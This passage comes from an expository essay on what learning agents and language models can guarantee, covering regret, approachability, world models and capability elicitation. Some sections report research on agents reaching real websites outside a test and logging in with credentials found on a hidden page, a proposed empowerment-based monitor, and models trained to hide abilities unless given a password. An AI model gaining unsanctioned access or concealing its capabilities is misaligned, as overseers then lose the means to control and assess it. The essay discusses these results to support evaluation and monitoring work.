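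Many different sentences can describe the same state, so counting observations doesn't work. Song and colleagues instead trained neural networks to recognise which later observation followed from a given moment. The networks produced two scores, one using only the present observation and the other also using the action. The average difference between these scores estimates effective empowerment. In small text games where the researchers could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values, where 1 would mean the same order.

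They then tested four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, on four kinds of simulated websites. On three kinds, models with higher effective empowerment tended to do better at the tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping sites showed no such relationship, perhaps because the tasks required reasoning about prices as well as navigation. Across all the websites, the correlation was only 0.39.

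Some high scores came from influence that didn't help with the task. On the simulated Reddit site, 40% of the Qwen model's runs went to real websites outside the test, which raised its score. In a customer-service test, smaller models scored higher than larger ones on retail tasks because they made many kinds of invalid requests and received many kinds of error messages.

In one experiment on access, Song and colleagues removed the automatic log-in from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details had an average estimated mutual information of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative; the negative figure comes from the approximation. The difference was clear for passwords but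 not statistically significant for usernames, which makes sense because a username gives no access without its password.

The experiment suggests that a monitor could use jumps in empowerment to detect when an agent gains access, without a list of forbidden actions. But a low empowerment score doesn't show that the agent couldn't have gained access. GPT-4o never logged in without its one-step memory, although the site and the password were the same.

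## What can an agent guarantee while it is still learning?

Suppose an agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to a room where the agent gets a reward of 1 every minute, and the other leads to a room where it gets nothing. Neither room has a way out. The agent can ensure that it reaches the good room only if it already knows which door leads there, because it can't choose again after trying one.

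| Policy | Left door is good | Right door is good |
|---|---|---|
| open the left door | good room | bad room |
| open the right door | bad room | good room |

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical theory of an ideal learning agent, uses a version of this example to show that no single agent can do well in both environments. An agent that tosses a coin has a one-half chance of reaching the good room in either environment, and no policy guarantees a better chance.

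Each of the two environments has a best policy, but no single policy is best in both. This is the same gap as the one between beta- and alpha-effectivity. A learner's guarantee requires a single policy, because the learner must start acting before it knows which environment it is in.

### Environments that forgive mistakes

In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) look for conditions under which one policy can get the best possible long-run average reward in every environment on a list. The main obstacle is traps like the bad room. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, the agent can still reach the best long-run average.

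Recovery must also be fast. Suppose a machine locks after every wrong button press, for as long as it has already been running. A mistake in minute 1,000 then locks the machine for another 1,000 minutes. The agent can always recover, but each new mistake brings its average reward down to half the maximum or less. An agent that keeps testing its beliefs by trying other buttons will therefore never settle near the best average.

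Ryabko and Hutter rule this out with a stronger condition, value-stability. In a value-stable environment, an agent that takes any k actions, however bad, and then learns what the environment is can still catch up with an agent that acted well from the start, except for a loss that becomes negligible compared with k as k grows. They prove that for any countable list of value-stable environments, a single policy gets the best average reward in each of them. Roughly, the policy acts on one hypothesis about the environment, occasionally tests another under which it could get more reward, and drops any that its observations contradict.

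This theorem sets no time limit. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that must find the one correct output among N. Whatever order it tries them in, its first N − 1 attempts are all wrong in some environment. Maisy is in this position when she tries the combinations of her safe one by one.

Some definitions of successful learning are too weak to rule out entering the bad room. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) points out that an agent counts as asymptotically optimal even if it walks into a "hell" that it can't leave. Nothing it does there makes any difference, so from then on it does as well as the best policy would. This may be a fair way to judge an agent that couldn't have known better, but it doesn't guarantee a good result.

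### Regret

Another approach is to compare the agent with simple alternatives instead of with the best policy for the environment. Suppose that in each of T rounds an agent chooses one of K actions, and each action has a loss between 0 and 1 in that round. The agent's regret is

its own total loss − the total loss of the best single action.

The exponential-weights algorithm, also known as Hedge, keeps this number small. In each round it chooses an action at random, with probability proportional to the action's weight, e^(−η × the action's total loss so far). The number η determines how quickly the algorithm shifts towards actions that have done well.

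The total weight starts at K and falls whenever actions with a high probability lose. It can never fall below the weight of the best action. So the agent can lose a lot only if the best action loses nearly as much. If η is √(8 ln K / T), the agent's expected regret is at most

√((T/2) ln K),

a standard result that *MetaCURL* (2024) restates. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the bound is √(5,000 × 2.303), or about 107. That is 0.011 a round. The bound holds for every sequence of losses, with no assumption about how likely each sequence is.

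The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a simpler proof with a bound twice as large, and notes that a tighter analysis matches a lower bound on what any algorithm can guarantee. What the agent knows makes more difference. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves a bound for an agent that lowers η as it goes, and so doesn't need to know T in advance. An agent may also see only the loss of the action it took. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give the bound for EXP3, an algorithm for that case:

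| What the agent knows | Bound on regret | 10 actions, 10,000 rounds | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| all the losses after each round, and T | √((T/2) ln K) | 107 | 0.011 |
| all the losses after each round, but not T | √(T ln K) | 152 | 0.015 |
| only the loss of the action it took | √(7TK ln K) | 1,270 | 0.127 |

Low regret is useful only if some single action does well. If all ten actions lose 1 in every round, the agent has zero regret but still loses every round. In matching pennies, though, one side of the coin always matches at least half the time. If Ann uses exponential weights for 10,000 rounds, her expected regret is at most 59, so she can expect at least 4,941 matches whatever Ben does. This is close to the half she can guarantee by the minimax theorem. If Ben shows heads 7,000 times, she can expect at least 6,941 matches, even without knowing his habits in advance.

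### What regret leaves out

Regret is calculated with the losses held fixed, but an opponent might have reacted differently to different play. Suppose our shop and a rival each choose a high or a low price every week. Each earns 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one shop charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. The rival always copies the price our shop charged the week before.

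If our shop always charges the low price, the rival does too, and our shop earns 1 a week. It has no regret, because charging the high price against the rival's low price would have earned 0. But if our shop had always charged the high price, the rival would have done the same, and our shop would have earned 3 a week.

Arora and colleagues object that regret compares the agent's result with one that could never happen, in which the agent acts differently but the opponent still reacts to the agent's original actions. An algorithm could even keep its regret low by finding an action that makes every alternative look bad and repeating it. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

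Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret* instead, which is the agent's total loss minus the loss it would have had from playing the best single action throughout, with the opponent reacting to that action. Always charging the low price has a policy regret of about 2 a week.

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. The proof is similar to the example of the two doors. The opponent chooses one action as the bad one. If the agent takes it in the first round, the agent has a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise it has no loss. With two actions, the agent takes one of them first with probability at least one half. If the opponent makes that the bad action, the agent's expected policy regret is at least about half the number of rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in each round after the first.

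The agent can do better if the opponent reacts only to the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into batches longer than m. The agent repeats one action throughout each batch and gives an ordinary learning algorithm the batch's average loss. Actions from earlier batches affect only the first m rounds of the current one. For example, if our shop changes its price at most once every ten weeks, a switch to the high price earns 0 in the first week and 3 in each of the other nine, for an average of 2.7. A switch to the low price earns 4 in the first week and 1 in each of the others, for an average of 1.3. The algorithm can now learn that the high price is better.

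Batches make learning slower. With ordinary algorithms for this setting, regret grows in proportion to T^(1/2), but with batches, policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3). Cutting the average regret per round to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds with ordinary algorithms and about 1,000 times as many with batches.

### Blackwell's approachability theorem

An agent may care about several quantities, such as cost and water level, and want their long-run averages to be acceptable together. In 1956 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when it can guarantee this. Suppose an agent and an opponent play the same game repeatedly, and each round produces a list of numbers. A set S of such lists is *approachable* if the agent has a policy under which, whatever the opponent does, the distance between the average list and S shrinks to zero with probability one.

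Blackwell's theorem covers sets that are closed (they include their boundary) and convex (they contain the line segment between any two of their points). Such a set S is approachable exactly when, for every way the opponent might randomise in a single round, the agent can randomise so that the expected result is in S.

So it is enough for the agent to have an answer to each opponent strategy, even if no one answer works against all of them. This is not enough in a single round. Suppose Ann wants her proportion of heads to equal Ben's. If she knew he would show heads with probability q, she could do the same. But she has to choose her probability first, and Ben can then show whichever side makes the expected difference between them larger.

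Over many rounds, Ann can copy the side Ben showed last time. Her total number of heads is then never more than one away from his, so after 10,000 rounds their proportions differ by at most 0.0001. She still can't be sure of matching him in any particular round, but she can make up for each difference in the next one.

Blackwell's general method corrects the average in a similar way:

1. If the average so far is outside S, find the nearest point of S.
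2. Draw the boundary through that point at right angles to the line from the average. Because S is convex, all of it lies on the far side.
3. Choose a way of randomising that puts the expected result of the next round on the far side, or on the boundary, whatever the opponent does.

The third step is possible because being on the far side of a boundary depends on a single number, so the minimax theorem applies. If the agent has an answer to each opponent strategy, it also has one way of randomising that works against all of them. Repeating these steps pulls the average back towards S.

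The theorem can fail if S is not convex. Suppose Ann wants to have shown only tails if Ben has mostly shown heads, and only heads if he has mostly shown tails. For any fixed proportion of heads he might show, she has a response that achieves this. But if he shows heads for 1,000 rounds and then tails for 2,000, her record would have to switch from all tails to all heads just after round 2,000, when his tails first outnumber his heads. This is impossible because one round barely changes an average over 2,000 rounds.

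Low regret is a special case of approachability. Each round gives a list showing, for each action, how much more the agent lost than that action would have lost, and S contains the lists with no positive numbers. The agent has an answer to each opponent strategy, the action that is best against it, so it can bring its average regret down to zero. Like the regret bounds, this result requires the agent to play the same game every round, which is not possible in the two-doors example.

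### What a reliable agent must have learned

So far the agent has learned which actions to take. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what else it must have learned if it can reliably reach many different goals. They prove that one can recover a model of the environment from its policy alone. By a model they mean an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The theorem makes these assumptions:

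- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent sees the whole state, receives a goal as input, and never randomises.
- For every goal with up to n steps, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy would.

A goal may be a sequence, such as "reach the workshop, then the office", or a choice between sequences. If p is the true probability of some transition, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

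√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this error bound is about 0.07. Even for an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best policy (δ = 0.9), the error is at most 0.22, and it shrinks as the goals get longer. But the model may leave out rare events. If p is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the error bound is 0.015, which is larger than p.

The model comes from giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pressing a button starts a pump with probability 0.35. The agent must press it 20 times and get either at most k starts or more than k, and its first action, turning left or right, commits it to one of these outcomes. For k = 6, "more than 6" is more likely, at 58%. For k = 7, "at most 7" is more likely, at 60%. The best agent therefore changes direction between k = 6 and k = 7, and dividing these values by 20 gives an estimate of 0.30 to 0.35 for the probability.

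An agent with a single goal may not need a model. A tank controller that always chooses "half" guarantees a normal level regardless of what it knows about the pump. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that the "model" in the "good regulator" theorem of 1970 may be just a policy that always does the same thing, though people often take the theorem to prove that any good controller must model what it controls. They also prove that one can't recover anything about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step.

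In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was small. The theorem does not establish whether an agent uses the model to plan.

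*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half. This limit excludes an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two halves of every either-or goal. Such an agent would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, but its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

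Cifuentes also shows that the agent need not see the whole state. The theorem covers even environments where all states look the same, because the goals are about the hidden states. In the proof, the best policy mostly moves at random, and the agent only has to know which half of the goal is likelier to come true that way. It may reach a goal without ever noticing. If the goals were about what the agent observes, an agent that always sees the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states. The result for partial observation is therefore weaker than it sounds, because someone who trains an agent usually wants it to react to what it sees.

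The assumption that every state is reachable from every other also rules out the two-door example. Both theorems describe an agent that has already learned, in a world where no mistake is permanent, so they don't show that an agent can learn this much safely.

### When the environment responds to the policy itself

Other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car more often once they know that cars of its type always give way. They are responding to the car's policy, not only to what it does at that moment. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents learning in environments that respond to their policies in this way. The agents are value-based, meaning they estimate the reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

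The name comes from Newcomb's problem. In this version, an agent can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open box that holds 5. A predictor who knows the agent's policy puts 10 in the closed box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking only that box.

| Policy | Reward for taking one box | Reward for taking both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
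| always one box | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| each half the time | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| always both | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to always take one box, which is worth 10. But in every row, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one, so a value-based agent that keeps exploring learns to take both and ends up with 5.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it uses has the highest expected reward, given that the agent has that policy. If a value-based agent keeps exploring, comes to estimate rewards accurately and chooses the action with the highest estimated reward more and more reliably, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes.

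A ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in the policy lead to only small changes in the environment's response, but the agent may never settle on it. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 otherwise. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time, for an average of 5. A common type of agent nearly always picks the action with the highest estimated value and explores only occasionally. It can't settle here, because Death usually goes to whichever city it favours.

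Agents whose action probabilities change smoothly with their estimates can do better. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, they reliably learned the best policy, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem and prove that such an agent almost surely never settles on a policy in it. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, and learning pushes the agent away from that policy when it is close.

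They suspect that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent always has the agent's own policy. An agent that always played rock would always draw, averaging 0. But because its opponent would also always play rock, paper would look better. Once both had switched to paper, scissors would look better, and then rock again. The only ratifiable policy is an equal mix of the three moves, which averages −3. In experiments the agents kept changing their favourite move, but nobody has proved that they never settle.

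These failures come from assigning values to individual actions when the reward depends on the whole policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) therefore uses a more direct evaluation of policies. It presents an agent for small Newcomb-like problems that chooses its policy to maximize the lowest expected reward among the possibilities it considers.

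A simpler remedy is to hold each policy fixed for many rounds, similar to the batches that Arora and colleagues use. Suppose the agent takes one box for 100 rounds and then both boxes for 100 rounds, and the predictor responds to the policy in force at the time. The agent then averages 10 per round with one box and 5 with both, and can choose correctly. But it has to follow each policy long enough to see the response, so this works only if no trial does lasting harm.

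## What can an agent do once its policy has been learned?

An agent can ensure an outcome if at least one of its policies guarantees it. This definition assumes that the agent selects among several policies, but a trained system has only the one that training fixed. If we count only that policy, the system can ensure whatever the policy guarantees, but it controls nothing, because it has no other policy that would prevent the result. It can ensure far more if we count every policy that someone could load into the same machine. Claims about what a trained system "can" do usually count more than the one learned policy but fewer than all the policies the machine could run.

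### Four sets of policies

Suppose the tank controller with four settings has a sensor that shows whether the pump is on. A policy assigns one setting to each of the two readings, so there are 16 policies. Four of them guarantee a normal level, by choosing "half" or "shut" when the pump is on and "open" or "half" when it is off.

An engineer now trains the controller, but only with the pump off. Eight of the 16 policies perform perfectly in this training, because "open" and "half" work equally well and training never tests how the controller responds to the other reading. Only four of those eight guarantee a normal level.

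The controller in this example stores its policy as a ranked list, though a real one might use a neural network. It ignores the sensor, uses the setting at the top of the list, and moves that setting to the bottom whenever the level is abnormal. The list starts as drain, open, shut, half. In the first trial, "drain" empties the tank, so the controller moves it to the bottom of the list. "Open" then gives a normal level every time, so the controller has learned always to choose "open".

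| Which policies count | Policies in the example | Does any of them guarantee a normal level? |
|---|---|---|
| those the interface allows | 16 | yes, four do |
| those the list can represent | always the same setting (4) | yes, "always half" |
| those within reach of more training, pump off | "always open" | no |
| those within reach of more training, pump sometimes on | "always open", "always shut", "always half" | yes, "always half" |
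| the policy in use | "always open" | no |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the training. With the pump off, "open" never fails, so further practice never changes the list. With the pump sometimes on, one flood moves "open" to the bottom and one dry tank does the same to "shut", which leaves "half" on top permanently. An engineer who can tolerate only one failure can't reach that policy, because learning it takes both.

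Under the policy in use, the controller can ensure exactly what it could if its valve had jammed open. It can ensure "flood or normal" but nothing narrower, even though its record in training was perfect.

### Would it succeed if it "tried"?

People say that a language model, a program that writes text one word or part of a word at a time, "can" pass an exam, although nobody has listed its policies. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that such a claim means, roughly, that the model would reliably succeed if it "tried".

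In the full definition, a model is able to do X if, under some background conditions, the following holds reliably across test questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, the output succeeds at X. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing each next word. Harding and Sharadin place these outside the model because testers vary them from one test to the next.

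Harding and Sharadin reject a simpler definition, which would require only reliable success under some background conditions, because success can be a coincidence. In their example, Kevin can separate Ming vases from forgeries, but only because he has memorised the vases in the test, or because the forgeries happen to be the ones in the worst condition. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, did well at judging whether one statement follows from others, but it relied largely on simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples where those rules give the wrong answer.

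To make "trying" testable, Harding and Sharadin change the input and watch the output. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34:

1. Make a change that matters, such as replacing 23 with 24. If the model is trying to add, its answer should change.
2. Make a change that doesn't matter, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34". The answer should stay the same.

An output of 57 fails the first check if the prompt also includes an instruction to answer 57 whatever the question, and it fails the second if the prompt is a request for a random number between 50 and 60. In both cases, the output is not evidence that the model can add. An output can also pass both checks and be wrong, since a model can try to add and fail.

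A tester then collects many outputs under several background conditions, discards those that fail the checks, and looks at how often the rest succeed. If few outputs remain, the result is weak evidence.

These checks don't suit every guarantee. A controller that always chooses "half" keeps the level normal whatever the pump does, but its output never responds to anything, so it fails the first check just as "always open" does. Harding and Sharadin offer the checks as only one way to detect trying and suggest also examining a model's internal workings, but doing so for the ranked list would reveal nothing more. An agent can therefore ensure a result without trying to, so a definition based on trying defines something other than ensuring.

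### Objections to "would if it tried"

Under Moore's version of this analysis, Maisy is able to open the safe if her first guess at the combination would happen to be right. Harding and Sharadin avoid that result by requiring success across many questions, but other counterexamples are harder for them to handle.

If further training works so well that no prompt can get a model to attempt hate speech, the model seems to have lost the ability to produce it, even though it writes fluently and would perhaps still succeed if it tried. Conversely, a nervous dancer may be able to dance, yet flail whenever she tries.

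Harding and Sharadin suggest a repair from earlier work by Mandelkern and others. An agent can do X if some action is practically available to it and, if it tried that action, it would typically do X. The dancer, for example, may dance well if she tries only to follow the music. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin measure an action's availability by the total probability of the texts that would count as performing it.

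The repair handles both cases, but it again requires a list of available actions, which the conditional had seemed to make unnecessary. It also makes availability a matter of degree, so someone has to decide whether an action with a one-in-a-billion probability counts as available. Schwarz's test for available decisions, which varies the agent's beliefs and desires, is hard to apply to a system that may have neither.

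The words "some background conditions" also need care, because a person usually chooses the prompt. In coalition terms, the definition describes what the model and the prompter can do together. That is the right thing to examine if the concern is misuse. But if a company promises that its model will never reveal a password, the prompter belongs to the environment, and the model has to keep the password secret under every prompt.

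Software around a model can also change what the model can do. Harding and Sharadin say that if a perfect filter blocks every harmful output, the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the ability in that setting. Here too, the answer depends on where we draw the agent's boundary.

### Bringing out an ability or creating one

A model may fail at a task and then succeed after fine-tuning, which is further training on a set of examples. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success does not directly show that the old model could do the task. They add that if the fine-tuning took very little computing, the success is indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability.

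Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define the difference using a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce within limits on sampling, search and further training. Elicitation makes behaviours in this set more likely, while creation adds behaviours to it. Language models give some probability to a vast number of texts, so checking whether a behaviour has any probability at all would not be enough.

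They apply the distinction to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful outputs. Trainers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The policy that does best under this rule gives each response a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000:

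| Chance of a right answer before | Chance after |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 45 million |

In the top row, the model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. On Li and Liu's account, the training only made a rare behaviour common, though the change looks like a new ability. They suggest giving the original model many attempts to see whether it already produces the behaviour.

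In theory, a smaller β would raise even the probability in the bottom row to near certainty. In practice, trainers reward only the responses they have sampled, and a thousand samples would almost certainly include no right answer to reward. Li and Liu think training can make such behaviours achievable only if it also changes how the model arrives at its responses, a change they count as creation. Examples include searching through partial solutions, rewarding useful steps along the way, and letting the model use tools.

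They admit that there is no single way to measure accessible support, since it depends on the model, the sampling method and the computing budget. The sampling method can rule out a response entirely. A common method samples only from the most likely next words that together make up 95% of the probability, so a response that needs any other word will never appear, however many attempts the model gets.

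### How much information did training add?

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information that a model takes in during fine-tuning. Imagine that Alice sends Bob the correct labels for a set of training examples, and both have the same model. The model predicts each label before Alice sends it, and a label to which it gave probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. Both copies then learn from the label. The measure is

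excess description length = total cost of the n labels − n × average cost of a new label after training.

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels and the model starts by guessing, so that each label costs 1 bit:

| What happens | Cost of the labels | Cost of 100 new labels after training | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cost drops to 0.1 after three examples | 12.7 bits | 10 bits | 2.7 bits |
| the cost falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 | about 55 bits | 10 bits | about 45 bits |
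| the labels are random | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits |

The models in the first two rows start and finish with the same performance, so comparing their scores before and after training would not distinguish them. But the first model needed very little information, which suggests that it already had the skill and only had to learn which skill the task required. Random labels give zero because memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

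In most of the cases that *Bits That Count* classes as elicitation, the model needed very little information, and often a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of its best performance. Teaching a new ability took orders of magnitude more information. The strongest evidence is an intervention in which Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with the usual symbol. This cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100.

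Another approach is to limit how much of the model may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

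Excess description length is a limited test for elicitation. So far it covers only training on labelled examples, and its value for the same model and data can change with the training method. It can also make a rare skill look unimportant. If a rule saves 1 bit on each input where it applies, but applies to only 1% of inputs, learning it adds about 0.01 bits per example. A small value may therefore mean either that the model already had the skill or that the test hardly uses it.

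### With enough training, can any model do anything?

One might object that, with enough of the right examples, trainers can give a network almost any policy it can represent. Nearly every representable policy would then be "within reach", and saying that a model can do something would be trivial.

A claim about ability has to state a budget, just as a claim about how long the rower can stay above the falls has to state her strength. The trained tank controller can reach "always half" with a budget of two failures but not with a budget of one. Both claims are definite, and the existence of a larger budget doesn't make either of them trivial.

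The budget must limit information as well as computing, since otherwise a trainer could supply the answer. Maisy's safe has ten billion combinations, so a random one takes about 33 bits to specify. A hint of b bits can multiply her best chance of guessing right by at most 2ᵇ, so with a 20-bit hint her chance is still no better than about 1 in 9,500. If she reliably opens the safe after such a hint, she must already have known something about the combination. A 34-bit hint, however, could be the combination itself. The same reasoning applies to a prompt or a set of training examples.

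The relevant budget depends on who might use the model. An ordinary user can only write prompts, while someone with a copy of the model's parameters can also fine-tune it. A safety claim that allows only for prompts doesn't cover people who can fine-tune the model.

The elicitation method matters as well as the budget. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best and a few worked examples in the prompt helped to some extent. Activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a network while it runs, was not effective.

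Yet steering has worked well elsewhere. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of two versions of one model, only one with a certain skill, and added the difference to another model's activity. This raised Qwen1.5-7B's score on a mathematics test from 8.0% to 20.1% without any training of that model. On another test, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% scored by the version its developers had trained further. So when an attempt at elicitation fails, the model may lack the ability, or the method may be wrong for that model. A tester who used only steering could have wrongly concluded that the password-locked models lacked abilities they had.

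### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new reasoning abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

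To illustrate this measure, suppose the original model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it has a 90% chance on 70 of them and no chance on the other 30.

| Attempts per problem | Original model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did much better than their originals with one attempt, but the originals solved more problems once the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. Two trained models known for good results on a harder test began nearly 30% ahead of their originals, but the originals still overtook them.

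Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain these results, since a model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the harder test, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the original models' success, though the second comparison is very small. They also note that with an astronomically large k, even random text would contain a right answer, so the comparison is informative only for realistic numbers of attempts.

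*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that training can move the limit on what a model can solve, if some outside structure makes the problems it never solves informative. It accepts that standard training often leaves the limit where it was, because such problems give the model no success to learn from. It counts the limit as moved when the model solves new problems with the same number of attempts.

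A curriculum, which puts easier tasks first, can provide that structure. Suppose a problem has two stages, and a model completes each with a probability of 1%. It solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, so the chance of any success in 256 attempts is about 2.5%. If practising the first stage separately raises its success rate to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 0.9% of the time, and the chance of any success in 256 attempts rises to about 90%. Ordinary reinforcement learning now has successes to reward, and Li and Liu would now call the behaviour accessible.

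The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Yue and colleagues make their claim about the methods in use when they wrote, and they call for better exploration and longer training. They also found that a model can gain new reasoning patterns by learning from a stronger model's answers. Their results are good evidence that the training they tested mostly made models more likely to solve problems they could already sometimes solve, but not that reinforcement learning can do nothing else.

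*Flat-RLVR* (2026) takes 256 samples per problem from both the original model and the trained one, then sorts the problems into four groups: solved by both models, only by the original ("forgotten"), only by the trained model ("newly solved"), or by neither. These groups are unreliable for hard problems because a single correct sample counts as solving a problem. If both models have the same 0.5% chance per sample, each misses the problem in all 256 samples about 28% of the time. The problem then has a 20% chance of appearing as "forgotten" and a 20% chance of appearing as "newly solved", even though training did not change the chance of solving it. Repeating the whole test with fresh samples would show how much of each group is noise.

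### From "can produce" to "can ensure"

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore gets this far:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 128 | 72% |
| 256 | 92% |
| 1,024 | 99.997% |

A model that fails a problem 99 times out of 100 can still have a pass@256 of 92% on it. If the model acts only once, the relevant figure is its 1% success rate. The 92% is useful only if failed attempts do no lasting harm and someone can recognise a success. When a program has to pass a set of tests, for example, the model and the tests together can come close to guaranteeing a working result. This doesn't work for a safe that locks permanently after three wrong tries. Even 1,024 attempts don't ensure a success in the strict sense, because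 all of them may fail.

Requiring a higher success rate narrows the gap but does not close it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes, measured by how long a skilled person would take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. If a job consists of ten independent tasks at the 80% horizon, the model completes all ten only about 11% of the time. To complete all ten 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each about 99% of the time.

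An average success rate does not show how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two systems each succeed on half of their attempts across 100 tasks. One has an even chance on every task, while the other always completes the same 50 and never completes the rest. With ten attempts per task, the first completes nearly all 100 at least once, and the second still completes only 50. But the second is more dependable on those 50, so it is the better choice for them if the user can tell which they are and has only one attempt.

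A perfect test record does not guarantee that a policy will always succeed. A system that fails 1% of the time still has an 8% chance of succeeding 256 times in a row. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the system, and tests of the tank controller with the pump off would not. To show that a learned policy ensures a result, one has to check what it does in every state the environment may be in, which is the aim of formal verification.

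## How can a guarantee be proved for a learned policy?

Once training has fixed an agent's policy, we only need to check whether it leads to the outcome whatever the environment does, rather than search for a policy that does. To check this, we can treat the policy and the environment as one system, in which only the environment still has choices, and examine every path the system can take.

Suppose the rower on the river drifts whenever she is at the jetty and rows upstream everywhere else. With her choices fixed, the river reduces to this table:

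| Where she is | Calm | Headwind |
|---|---|---|
| jetty | pool | pool |
| pool | jetty | pool |
| bend | pool | rapids |
| rapids | bend | falls |

This policy keeps her above the falls if she starts at the jetty, because from there she only ever reaches the jetty and the pool. If she starts at the bend, two windy minutes in a row carry her over the falls.

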